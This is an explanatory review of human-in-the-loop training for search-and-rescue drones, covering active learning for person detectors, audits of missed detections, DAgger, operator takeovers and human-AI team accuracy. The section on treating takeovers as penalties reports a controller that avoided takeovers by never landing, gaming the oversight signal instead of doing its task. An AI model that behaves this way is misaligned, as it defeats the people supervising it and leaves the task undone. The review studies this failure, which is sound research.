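Later bird surveys show that results with few labels can vary a lot between species. *21 000 birds in 4.5 h* (2021) describes a detector trained with only 200 labelled examples per class. It found royal terns, the most abundant species, with 90% precision and 90% recall. Precision and recall were 60% and 68% for Caspian terns, and 20% and 88% for gulls, so four out of five birds it labelled as gulls were something else. Caspian terns and gulls made up only about 7% of the total, so an overall count could look accurate despite these errors.

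More recent projects have tended to start from a broader model. *Automated Detection of Salvin's Albatrosses* (2025) used a general bird detector that already worked reasonably well on New Zealand's Bounty Islands. Training it further with labels from the islands and stronger image augmentation (artificial variations on the training pictures) markedly improved its accuracy, but the two changes were made together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone. SEAPOP's *Drones and artificial intelligence bring new precision to seabird monitoring* (2026) describes a project with far more labelling, in which researchers photographed 163 colonies over three breeding seasons and labelled more than 23,000 birds by hand.

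### Help from foundation models

Early in active learning, a detector trained on only ten labelled images is poor at both recognising objects and estimating its own uncertainty, so it selects poor images for people to label next. Burges and colleagues found that when labels were few, selecting images by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, did worse than random selection on all five of their collections of overhead images. They added up the entropy of all the detections in an image, which probably favours images full of spurious boxes.

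Recent work tries to get round this with foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad collections of images. One example is *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2026), which had funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. One foundation model proposes a box round anything in the image that looks like an object, and another traces the object's outline to tighten the box. Neither model has to identify the object. Software compares these boxes with the detector's own, and an image gets a high score for labelling if the two sets fit each other badly or if the detector's class predictions are uncertain. The system then picks high-scoring images whose objects look unlike those already labelled, and penalises images where the proposals are mostly fragments and duplicates.

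The table compares this method with others on DIOR, a collection of overhead images with many kinds of object. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over the classes.

| How images were chosen | 10 labelled images | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Entropy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Burges and colleagues | 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

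Both foundation-model methods clearly beat random selection. The 2026 method's lead over its predecessor could be chance, since repeated runs differed by about as much. Zhang and colleagues report the same results for random and entropy selection as Burges and colleagues, down to the error margins, so they may have copied these baselines instead of running them again. A score of 11.3 is still very low, and nobody should use a detector trained on 300 images chosen this way on a search.

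The advantage also depends on the task. On a ships-only collection, the method from Burges and colleagues scored 50.5, compared with 47.8 for random selection. On DOTAv2, which has many tiny objects, it scored 7.9, compared with 9.2 for an older method. The foundation model has difficulty outlining small objects, which suggests the method may also struggle with images from search drones, where a person may cover only a few pixels.

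Foundation models can also save annotators from redrawing some boxes. Early in training, a detector often classifies an object correctly but misplaces the box, so a person has to redraw it. Zhang and colleagues replace the detector's box with the foundation model's tighter one. With 20 labelled ship images, this raised their score for tightly fitting boxes from about 22% to 57%. In the earlier version of this technique, by Burges and colleagues, the benefit faded after about 50 images. On ships, the score levelled off at about 58% with swapped boxes but reached 85% with the detector's own, so a team should stop swapping once the detector has caught up.

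Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Burges and colleagues tested their system with human annotators. Eight experts each had 50 minutes to label half-built houses in overhead images. Four used the new system, and four labelled random images with ordinary suggestions. Those using the new system accepted about 52 suggested boxes on average, compared with 13 in the other group, and drew slightly fewer by hand. Detectors trained on their labels had an average precision of 34, compared with 28, under a fairly lenient standard for the position of the box. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and the gain could have come from either the new system's choice of images or its suggested boxes.

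How labelling effort is measured also matters, because three hundred images of crowded car parks take much longer to label than three hundred of open water. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) measured effort in boxes, using everyday photographs. With one of its two detectors, leading methods that select whole images did no better than random selection. Asking people about single objects can take less work, and Liang and colleagues claim to match other active-learning methods on aerial images with nearly 75% less labelling. *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (2025) goes further by starting with a detector that can look for anything a user describes in words and adapting it with a few well-chosen labels.

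Most of these results come from satellite and other overhead collections, so they are indirect evidence about low-flying drones.

### The misses nobody labels

Suppose a fire service saves every alert that its operators answer and retrains its model on the answers. The saved pictures will include many logs that the model mistook for people. However many alerts operators answer, the pictures won't include anyone the model missed in an otherwise empty frame, such as a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, because no alert went out. Retraining might well reduce false alarms, and so raise precision, but leave recall as poor as before.

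Incomplete labels could even make recognition worse. Suppose the model flags a log in a frame but misses a swimmer. If the operator corrects only the log and the engineers treat the frame as fully labelled, the swimmer counts as background, and retraining teaches the model to ignore similar swimmers. Liang and colleagues warn about this effect in partly labelled aerial images and change their training method to reduce it. A simpler precaution is to have somebody search the whole frame before it goes into the training set.

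Several systems that appear to cover the model's weaknesses leave out images, or parts of images, in which the detector found nothing. *Streamlined Hybrid Annotation Framework Using Scalable Codestream for Bandwidth-Restricted UAV Object Detection* (El Khoury, Godelaine and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get human help over a slow radio link. The drone sends a coarse image, a detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, and an expert receives sharp versions of the tiles with the least confident boxes. At half a minute per tile, the expert gets through ten in five minutes. A tile with no box never reaches the expert, even if it contains an aircraft that can't be seen in the coarse image. Burges and colleagues propose only images in which the detector and the foundation model agree on at least one object. This avoids wasting time on empty images, but it also leaves out images where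 the detector missed everything.

Zhang and colleagues can show annotators objects that only the foundation model proposed, which should recover some missed objects. However, on DOTAv2, even 200 proposals per image did not cover about 12% of the known objects.

The model's alerts alone can't be used to estimate how often it misses people, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the frames in which it found nothing. Suppose the fire service has 10,000 such frames from separate moments, and a reviewer searches a random 500 and finds a person in five. That is 1% of the sample, so the best estimate is that about 100 of the 10,000 frames contain someone the model missed. If the model correctly flagged 300 other frames, its recall is about 300 ÷ 400, or 75%. This estimate is rough, because five finds in 500 are compatible with anything from about 30 to 230 missed frames, which puts recall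 somewhere between 56% and 90%.

As a rule of thumb, if nobody appears in n random frames, the true share of frames with people in them is probably below 3 ÷ n. For 500 frames that is 0.6%, so up to 60 frames with people in them could remain.

The sample has to be random. If the reviewer picks frames that look suspicious, or the software picks frames with faint candidates, the misses they find may be useful for training, but the service can't use them to estimate the total number of misses.

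When targets are very rare, a small random audit reveals little about how many remain. After Kellenberger and colleagues had labelled 250 patches, 122 animals remained in about 54,000 others. An audit of 500 random patches would be expected to find about one, and finding 20 would take nearly 9,000 patches. The next 250 patches from the active search contained only 30 more animals. A ranger could easily have taken this decline to mean that the survey was almost complete, but 92 animals were still missing. Kellenberger and colleagues knew this only because they had already labelled every image.

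An agency can learn more from an audit by sampling some conditions more heavily, such as dusk or dense trees, and then weighting the results by each condition's share of the footage. The misses it finds can also guide further labelling. If three of five missed people were lying still on mud, reviewers can search all the other frames of muddy banks and add those labels to the next round of training. The random sample is more useful as a test set, so it makes sense to keep at least part of it out of training.

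### Wrong labels, repeated frames and forgetting

Active learning makes labelling errors more damaging. It sends people the most ambiguous images, which they are most likely to get wrong, and a small batch leaves few correct labels to outweigh a mistake. Kellenberger and colleagues kept their rounds to 50 patches because they expected tired annotators to make errors. Their 2014 labels came from online volunteers, and the researchers checked them several times before using them. Having two people label each difficult image independently, with a third to settle disagreements, should catch many errors. It won't help when both people share the same bias, or when the image doesn't show enough to decide, in which case an "unclear" label is better than a guess.

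An annotator in a hurry may accept a suggested box that is wrong. If the suggestion came from the model being trained, the model then learns its own mistake as a correct, human-checked label.

Labelling repeated frames also wastes effort. At 30 frames per second, a drone that circles one log for a minute records 1,800 pictures of it. In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments*, Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on about 1,000 images per species from ground-camera video, taking the images either from only some of the video sequences or from all of them. Detectors trained on images from all the sequences scored much higher, although the number of labels was the same. The range of backgrounds mattered far more than variety in the animals. A search team would therefore probably gain more from labelling a few frames from each of fifty rivers than hundreds from one.

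However, the detectors with the higher scores had trained on almost all the backgrounds in the test, so those scores do not predict how well they would perform in a new place.

Retraining can also make a model worse at what it used to do well, because training on snow changes the same weights that the model used to recognise swimmers in summer. In a hypothetical case, recall in snow might rise from 40% to 65% while recall on summer rivers falls from 80% to 70%. A team that tested only in snow would miss the drop. Kellenberger and colleagues retrained their detector on the 2015 labels but did not test it again on the 2014 images, so they can't rule out a similar loss. In 2018 they had dealt with a related problem, in which training on large numbers of empty pictures could make the detector lose its ability to recognise animals. They solved it by starting with only pictures that contained animals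 and adding the empty ones later.

To keep a model from forgetting one season as it learns another, engineers usually mix older images into each round of retraining. They should also keep a fixed test set for every condition the drone may meet, and test each new version on all of them. If summer recall falls too far, they can keep the old model for summer flights and use the new one when it snows.

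### Showing that corrections helped somewhere new

A model nearly always improves on images that people have just corrected, because it has trained on the answers. Improvement on other images from the same survey is better evidence, and Kellenberger and colleagues found it. But both their surveys covered the same reserve, and they left tests in other places for future work. The albatross study shows that local labels, together with augmentation, can help at the site where people collected them. A search team faces the harder question of whether labels from past searches help on a river where nobody has labelled any images.

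The foundation-model studies provide little evidence of how well a model would perform in a new region. Burges and colleagues took all their images of half-built houses from one region and divided them at random into training and test sets, so a test house could be next door to a training house. They also divided another collection at random, as did Zhang and colleagues. The studies still compare methods of choosing images fairly, because familiar surroundings help every method equally.

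A convincing test would set aside whole sites from training before anyone chooses images to label. At these sites, people would label every object in a random sample of frames without seeing the model's boxes, so that objects the model missed are counted. Three models would then run on the same frames: the old one, one retrained on the corrections, and one retrained on an equal number of labels from randomly chosen images. Comparing the second model with the first would show whether retraining helped, and comparing it with the third would show whether the method of choosing images added anything.

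Engineers should also compare the models' recall at the same number of false alarms per frame. A retrained model may find more people only because it reports more detections overall, which engineers could also achieve by lowering the old model's confidence threshold.

Finally, evaluators should report results for each site. Ten thousand frames from one valley mostly show the same rocks and light, so they are closer to a single trial than to ten thousand. An average across sites can also hide those where the new model does worse than the old one.

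## How do human takeovers improve how a drone flies?

People can also teach a drone to fly better. Several times a second, a learned controller takes in the camera image and other sensor readings and outputs a command, such as a turn or a speed, which the autopilot carries out. Each command changes what the camera sees next, so a controller that turns too far makes its next decision from the wrong place. An object detector's mistake, such as taking a log for a swimmer, has little effect on the next frame.

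### How small errors grow

The simplest way to train a controller is imitation learning. A pilot flies the task, engineers record the images and commands, and the controller learns to output the command the pilot gave for each image.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) explains why copying a pilot's recorded flights goes wrong in a forest. Pilots steer round trees early, so most recordings show straight flight with trees off to the side. The controller makes mistakes, and eventually it heads straight for a tree at closer range than the pilot ever did. It then needs to turn hard, but the recordings contain no hard turns to copy.

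Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss how bad this can get. Suppose the controller gives a wrong command with probability ε in situations from the pilot's own flights, and a flight lasts T commands. If mistakes had no consequences, the expected number would be Tε. But one mistake can take the drone somewhere unfamiliar, where in the worst case every remaining command is wrong too. If the first mistake is equally likely at each step, the expected number is at most

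εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε ≈ T²ε ÷ 2

(The general bound is T²ε, because mistakes may cluster at the start.) For a 30-second flight at ten commands a second, T is 300. With ε at 0.001, the expected number of mistakes could rise from 0.3 to about 45. A drone over an open field would make far fewer mistakes, since a slight drift hardly changes its view.

A low error on recorded flights is weak evidence that a controller can fly a drone by itself. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a controller on about 5.5 million frames from an automatic expert flying in simulated forests. Its median velocity error was 0.02 metres per second on recordings held back from training, yet it failed all 60 missions when it flew by itself. The controller received its own last command as an input and had learned to repeat it, because the expert's commands barely changed from one frame to the next. Swapping in a different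 camera image changed its output by only 0.01 metres per second.

Drones trained by imitation can be less safe in real flight than in simulation. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) reports that a small drone trained by plain imitation had a safety rate of 41% in simulation and 25% in a physical copy of the same obstacle course.

### Labelling the drone's own mistakes

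DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to fix this. It collects the pilot's advice about the situations that the controller actually gets into:

1. The pilot demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first controller.
2. The controller flies. The pilot moves a joystick as if flying, but the drone ignores it, and software records the pilot's commands alongside the images.
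3. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain, which also helps to prevent forgetting.
4. They repeat the last two steps and keep the controller that performs best in tests.

Ross and colleagues proved that with DAgger the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the length of the task, T, instead of T². The proof requires that some controller of the chosen type can match the pilot in all the situations collected, and that the number of rounds grows with T. For costs such as crashes, the benefit also depends on whether the pilot could recover from a bad command, and it may disappear if one wrong turn puts the drone where nobody could save it.

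Ross and colleagues ran only three rounds in their forest experiment. They used a 420-gram drone on a light tether, which flew forward at a fixed speed while the controller steered it left or right. Pilots found it awkward to label the video without controlling the drone. They couldn't feel how it would respond, so they turned the joystick too far. A line on the screen showing the direction of their command helped. They also reacted late, so the researchers let them label the video at a third of its normal speed. Because DAgger would otherwise let a poor controller crash the drone, the pilot could take over or force a landing.

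After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park and about 40 metres in dense forest, compared with more than 220 and about 80 metres for the pilot. In a separate part of the park absent from the training data, the drone flew over 100 metres without crashing before reaching the limit of its radio range. This is evidence that it can fly in a new place, though the surroundings were similar. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with the labels. In the park, 29% happened because the camera's view was too narrow, typically when the drone turned away from one tree and hit another beside it.

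More rounds of correction and retraining don't always help. Lee used DAgger in simulation, with a program in place of the pilot, and the first round raised the success rate from zero to 21.1%. The five controllers from later rounds scored between 11.1% and 15.6% and still tended to copy their last command. Adding a separate check on unsafe commands raised the success rate to 52.2%.

### Flying the recovery

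A drone can learn from takeovers, in which a person flies it out of trouble. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) describes the cycle for a robot arm, which is the same for a drone. The controller runs while an operator stands by. When the arm or drone gets into a bad position, the operator takes control, corrects the problem and hands control back. Engineers add the recorded correction to the training demonstrations, retrain the controller and repeat.

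Unlike in DAgger, the person taking over can feel how the drone responds, and the drone doesn't have to crash to provide an example. However, this method records commands only when the person steps in. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) points out that it also needs someone to watch constantly and react in time, with no guarantee of how many corrections will be enough.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), a US Army Research Laboratory study, compared takeovers with plain imitation in AirSim, a drone simulator from Microsoft. The drone had to land on a small pad on top of a ground vehicle. Each episode began at a random position at a fixed height and ended when the drone touched down or after 500 steps, about 48 seconds. A landing succeeded if the drone came down within 0.5 metres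 of the pad's centre.

The controller had 15 inputs. Twelve gave the drone's position, its orientation and how fast it was moving and turning. The other three gave the pad's position and radius in the image from a downward-facing camera. Hand-written software located the pad in the image, so the controller didn't have to learn to do that. The controller output joystick commands for roll, pitch, yaw and throttle.

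Four people trained controllers from a random network each time, in three ways: with only demonstrations, with only takeovers, or with demonstrations in the first half of the episodes and takeovers in the second. To take over, they held down the joystick trigger, and the controller retrained in the background on their flying. They repeated this with totals of 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes, and each trained controller then attempted 100 landings. The table gives the average success rate for two of the totals, with the standard error across trainers.

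| Training episodes | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.00% ± 8.95 | 74.75% ± 9.38 |
| 20 | 76.25% ± 2.72 | 90.25% ± 5.63 |

The combination of demonstrations and takeovers also did best with 12 episodes, but had no clear lead with 4. Takeovers alone did worst with 8 or more episodes. One good reason to start with demonstrations is that a random network flies so erratically that the trainer has no basic skill to correct.

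Combining demonstrations with takeovers also took less data. With 20 episodes, the trainers supplied an average of 1,575 recorded commands, 38% fewer than with demonstrations alone. Averaged across all four episode totals, the reduction was 32%, and the success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher. Recording fewer commands did not necessarily save the trainers time, because they still had to watch the whole flight with a finger on the trigger during takeover episodes.

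The results are promising but not conclusive, because there were only four trainers. The 14-point gap at 20 episodes is a little over twice its standard error, assuming the two groups are independent. The tests also used the same simulated task as the training, so they don't show how the controller would perform in gusts or with a different pad. Goecks and colleagues expected the method to work much the same way on real drones, but they hadn't tried it.

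Experiments on robots that move around and handle objects support the comparison more strongly. In *I3L* (2026), the original controllers succeeded 25.6% of the time on average across eight tasks, some of them in the real world. Training on 100 extra demonstrations raised that average by 32.7 percentage points, while training on 100 corrected attempts raised it by 68.3.

### Takeovers in real orchards

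Few teams have used takeovers to train real robots as they operate. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) lists noisy sensors and delays in remote control among the reasons. Wei, Ragbir and colleagues ran the most substantial recent test on a drone. In *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (2025), they taught a drone to fly between rows of trees in California using an ordinary camera.

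At first the pilot controlled everything, but this gave inconsistent results, because a pilot might climb above the trees or fly very slowly. The drone then flew at a fixed height and a constant 0.6 metres per second, so the pilot corrected only the heading. The pilot supplied 23,557 examples at the start, then 5,193, 2,507 and 630 in three rounds of takeovers, about 35 minutes of flight in all. After the third round, the pilot was in control less than 10% of the time in the six training rows.

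The controller also worked outside the rows where it was trained. It flew two new rows in the same orchard with little help. In 2025 the researchers tested it in separate walnut and almond orchards in late spring, when the leaves were much denser than during its autumn and winter training flights. It completed a walnut row unaided but needed help with a protruding branch in an almond row. On average, it flew a shorter distance before a takeover in the new rows than in the training rows, but still further than the comparison controllers. It also had trouble where trees were missing on one side of a row.

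These flights are good evidence that a controller trained with takeovers can cope with moderately new conditions. They don't show how much the takeovers contributed, because every controller trained with them and none received the same number of extra demonstrations instead. The falling takeover rate is also an imperfect measure of progress, because Wei and colleagues found that the pilot waited longer to step in as the controller improved. That would lower the rate even if the drone flew no better.

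### Treating a takeover as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that lead to more of it, so nobody has to show it the right command. On a drone, this can take a dangerous number of attempts. In the 2018 landing experiment, a standard algorithm that was rewarded only for success couldn't land after 1,000 episodes when it had to learn all four commands. When the researchers fixed the descent and yaw, so that it had to learn only roll and pitch, it reached a 100% success rate after about 500 episodes.

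Human help can shorten this process. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, extended the landing work by starting with demonstrations and takeovers, then switching to reinforcement learning. In simulation, this method learned faster and needed fewer attempts than leading algorithms. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports faster training and better performance when people supplied rewards, actions and demonstrations. It describes its drone example as a simplified real-world one.

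A takeover can serve as the reward signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives the controller a negative reward when a takeover begins. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step. At ten commands a second, a command 2 seconds before the takeover carries about 0.82 of the penalty, and one 10 seconds before carries about 0.37. The controller can therefore learn to avoid an early drift as well as the final swerve before a takeover. It needs many flights to learn this, because harmless commands in the same stretch are penalised too. The pilot's recovery doesn't have to be skilful, because the controller learns from the takeover happening and doesn't need to copy what the pilot did.

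A controller may learn to avoid takeovers without doing its job. In a landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), RLIF avoided takeovers by staying away from the ground, while a rival method avoided them by landing. On a search, a drone that learned only from takeovers might stay away from the trees where a missing person is lying, so it also needs a reward for completing the task.

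### What a quiet operator means

Some methods also learn from the parts of a flight where nobody takes over, treating them as correct. This assumes that people can tell accurately when a correction is necessary. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions that assumption. If people can't tell, the lack of a takeover is poor evidence that they approved of the flying.

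People often notice a problem and wait before taking over. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observed that some human experts supervising simulated robots saw a slow mistake developing and waited to see whether the controller would recover. Others didn't react in time, or took control too late to prevent a crash. Distraction also delays the takeovers recorded in the data, and attention can fade over a long shift.

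The operator may also be unable to see the danger. In the forest flights, the human pilot had trouble picking out thin branches from the background, and hit them too. In the orchard, the video link was unreliable, so the pilot watched from outside without the drone's own view. If a drone flies towards a branch that its pilot can't see, the pilot won't take over, and the recording will look as if the pilot accepted the course.

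Operators also respond more readily to some failures than to others. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to step in when its progress stalled. A drone flying steadily towards a power line still appears to be making progress, so its operator might not take over until very late.

Even a small share of wrong approvals can mislabel many of the dangerous commands. Suppose an hour of flight contains 36,000 commands, of which 720 are dangerous, and the operator takes over for 70% of those. The other 216 count as approved. They make up only 0.6% of the approved commands, but 30% of the dangerous ones.

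An operator may also make no corrections because the situation never came up. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), users of a simulated drone game taught the drone to fly through a gate by nudging it in the right direction. They succeeded in 89.3% of games, with only tens of corrections. The drone mostly approached too high, so it learned the position of the gate's top edge accurately but almost nothing about the bottom edge, where it had hardly flown and nobody had corrected it.

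### Late and inconsistent takeovers

Suppose a drone starts to drift towards a tree and the pilot takes over four seconds later, just in time to turn violently away from the trunk. The controller can learn from this correction how to escape a collision, but not how to stay on course in the first place. If the training method treats flight without pilot intervention as correct, the controller also learns that the drift was acceptable. Zhu and colleagues found that learning from late takeovers was less effective overall than learning from prompt ones, mainly because late takeovers are worse at showing how to avoid the error.

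Inconsistent piloting causes a different problem. Many controllers, including the orchard one, learn by minimising the squared difference between their command and the pilot's. If a pilot avoids a tree by turning left at 45 degrees per second in one takeover and right at the same rate in another, and the images look alike, the error is smallest at the average of the two turns, which is zero, so the controller learns to fly straight at the tree. Varied reaction times cause a similar problem, because the controller averages gentle early turns with hard late ones.

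The pilot's commands can also be wrong. By the measure used in *Q-OIL*, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. These were simulated robot tasks and the figures may not carry over to flying, but they are a good reason not to treat every correction as expert advice. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mix of good and bad examples.

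Handing back control late is less dangerous but wasteful. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that if an operator keeps control after the robot has recovered, the recording fills with situations the controller already handles, so a smaller share of it is useful. Its software returns control automatically once the robot is back in familiar conditions.

Wei and colleagues dealt with late takeovers by stopping training after three rounds, because they found that pilots gave good corrections only up to that point. Retraining on the later, inconsistent corrections could have made the drone fly worse. The precaution is sensible, but training may have to stop while rare failures remain.

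Another option is to correct the timing afterwards. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a system that learns from takeovers to detect failures. It marks trouble as starting 1.5 seconds before the operator took control, and leaves out the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before takeover because it is too ambiguous to label. A fixed shift is easy to apply, but it can't be right for both a sudden gust and a slow drift.

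Zhu and colleagues instead ask the expert, after the event, roughly how tolerant they were being. Their software then compares stretches of driving or walking to learn which behaviour leads to takeovers. It rates a stretch without a takeover above one that ended in a takeover only if the expert was at least as strict during the first, so a distracted expert's failure to intervene counts for less. The controller learns to avoid behaviour that the software estimates is likely to lead to a takeover, and to copy the expert's corrections. In simulation, this worked better than methods that ignored the delay. It relies on experts knowing how late they were, which is harder for someone who never noticed the danger.

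All these repairs need good records. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logging what triggered each takeover, its purpose, what the controller proposed and what the robot did. The purpose matters because pulling a drone away from a wall teaches something different from showing it how to finish the route. A flight that needed help should count as assisted even if the drone completed the last part alone. The log won't include dangers that the operator missed, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the periods without takeovers, just as they should for a detector's empty frames.

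## Are a person and a model together more accurate than either alone?

An operator's labels and takeovers can improve the model for later flights. On the current flight, the operator must work with the model the drone already has, and their joint answer may be better or worse than either's alone.

Suppose a drone takes 1,000 pictures, of which 50 show one person each. The model flags 40 of those 50, along with 60 empty pictures. A reviewer checks the 100 flagged pictures and rejects 90% of the false alarms, but also mistakenly rejects 5% of the true detections. That leaves 38 true detections and 6 false alarms. Precision rises from 40% to 86%, while recall falls from 80% to 76%.

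The ten people the model missed are in the 900 pictures that the reviewer never opened, so even a perfect reviewer would leave recall at 80%. In general,

recall after review = model's recall × (1 − share of true detections the reviewer rejects)

The reviewer has to search the unflagged pictures to find any of the ten. Suppose the reviewer finds five but also mistakes 1% of the 890 empty pictures for sightings, which adds about nine false alarms.

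| | Model alone | Reviewer checks alerts | Reviewer checks alerts and searches the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found | 40 | 38 | 43 |
| False alarms | 60 | 6 | 15 |
| Precision | 40% | 86% | 74% |
| Recall | 80% | 76% | 86% |

Searching every picture finds the most people, but at 25 seconds a picture it takes almost seven hours, while checking only the alerts takes about 42 minutes.

### Different errors, and when to overrule

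The number of the model's ten misses that the reviewer finds depends partly on why the model missed them. Suppose the reviewer, searching every picture without help, would miss 15 of the 50 people. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the model's, about 3 people will be missed by both, and the combined sightings will cover about 47. But if mud-coloured clothing makes people hard for both to detect, the reviewer's 15 misses could include all ten of the model's, and the combined sightings would cover only 40.

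The person also has to know when to trust the model. Overruling it corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so

team's accuracy = model's accuracy + share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people working with a model were more accurate than either alone on bird pictures, but less accurate than the model alone at spotting fake hotel reviews. Both tasks used the same kind of interface, the same pool of participants and a model that was right 73% of the time. On bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. On hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model. Overruling the model therefore corrected 17 more answers per hundred than it spoiled on birds, but spoiled 4 more than it corrected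 on hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the model is wrong, which fits both results.

To improve on the model, a person needs some reason to doubt a particular answer. For example, a firefighter who knows there is a red buoy at a certain bend in the river has a good reason to reject the model's "swimmer" there. Being right on many of the cases where the model is wrong isn't enough. If the person and the model made unrelated errors on the hotel reviews, at least one of them was right about 88% of the time. The figure would still be 87% if the person had tossed a coin between "fake" and "genuine", because the coin would be right on half of the model's errors. Nobody could use those lucky answers, because nobody would know which ones they were.

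### The average across many tasks

The experiment with birds and hotel reviews is one of 106 that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in their meta-analysis. These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis measures each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

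On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended on which of the two was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone had outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI had been stronger.

This suggests that a reviewer is most useful where the model is weaker than the reviewer, which may well happen in conditions the model wasn't trained on. However, the experiments varied so much that their average result is a poor guide to any particular drone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work. Their average result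 was positive but too uncertain to show whether the arrangement helped.

The "better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because nobody knows which is better until after the test. A search team entering a new valley at dusk doesn't know whether its model or its reviewer will be more accurate there. On the hotel reviews, the combination was 4 points worse than the model but 14 points better than people alone, so it would have been a reasonable hedge for a team that couldn't tell in advance which was better. Where law or safety requires a person to make the decision, the comparison with people alone is more relevant.

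Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern in a newer and almost entirely separate set of experiments. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, but this is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

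This supports the earlier result, but it isn't an independent replication, because the same three researchers ran both analyses. In the second analysis, AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. That analysis also covers only generative AI, which excludes a typical drone detector. The 2024 analysis is more relevant to drones, and studies that use aerial images are more relevant still.

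### Searching photographs for missing people

Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, ran an experiment much like the opening example, drawing on the experience of Croatia's mountain rescue service. They placed people in realistic clothes and poses on rocky, bushy ground in Herzegovina and photographed them from a drone at about 50 metres. The experiment used 203 photographs from four of these mock searches. Only 23 of the photographs showed anyone, with 31 people in total. This is closer to a real search than HERIDAL, in which every picture contains at least one person, according to Pyrrö, Naseri and Jung (2021), in *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection*.

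Each of 48 participants searched the four missions, two with the model's boxes drawn on the photographs and two without. The table gives their average results. The numbers of people found and false alarms are totals over all four missions. The participants' totals are approximate because they come from applying average recall and precision to all 31 people in the missions.

| | Recall | Precision | People found | False alarms | Time per mission |
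|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 7% | 28 | 370 | Under 1 second per photograph |
| People with the model | 72% | 46% | 22 | 26 | 18.5 minutes |
| People alone | 66% | 53% | 20 | 18 | 25 minutes |

People with the model found slightly more of the missing than people alone did, and in about a quarter less time, but they raised more false alarms. The paper concludes that the boxes improved both recall and precision, but in its own figures precision fell from 53% to 46%. The six-point gain in recall is not very certain, because some participants found everyone in a mission and others found fewer than one person in five.

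The combination had much lower recall and much higher precision than the model alone, so which was better depends on how many false alarms a team can handle. The model drew 398 boxes, which correctly marked 28 people. No rescue service could send a ground party to every box, so somebody would have to sort them. When the participants did this, they passed over at least a fifth of the people the model had correctly marked. If the reviewer in the opening example had rejected a fifth of the true detections instead of 5%, recall would have fallen to 64%.

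A newer model would probably leave a person fewer false detections to sort through. Pyrrö and colleagues report a detector whose precision on HERIDAL was about 21 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

The participants and the model made different errors. In the mission at Popovo polje, some of the missing people wore black or white clothes and were easy to confuse with shadows and stones. The model marked one of these people, but only 12% of the participants who searched without its boxes found that person. Overall recall on that mission was 54% without boxes and 72% with them.

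At Stolac, which had the hardest terrain, the boxes seem to have lowered participants' recall, which was 76% without them and 63% with them. The model had missed two of the ten people, and one of the two was spotted by 44% of participants searching without boxes but only 19% of those who had them. Gotovac and colleagues think participants concentrated on the boxes and neglected the rest of the picture. That is plausible, but some of the gap could be chance. Only about 24 people saw each version of a mission, and the researchers picked out this case because so few participants had found the person.

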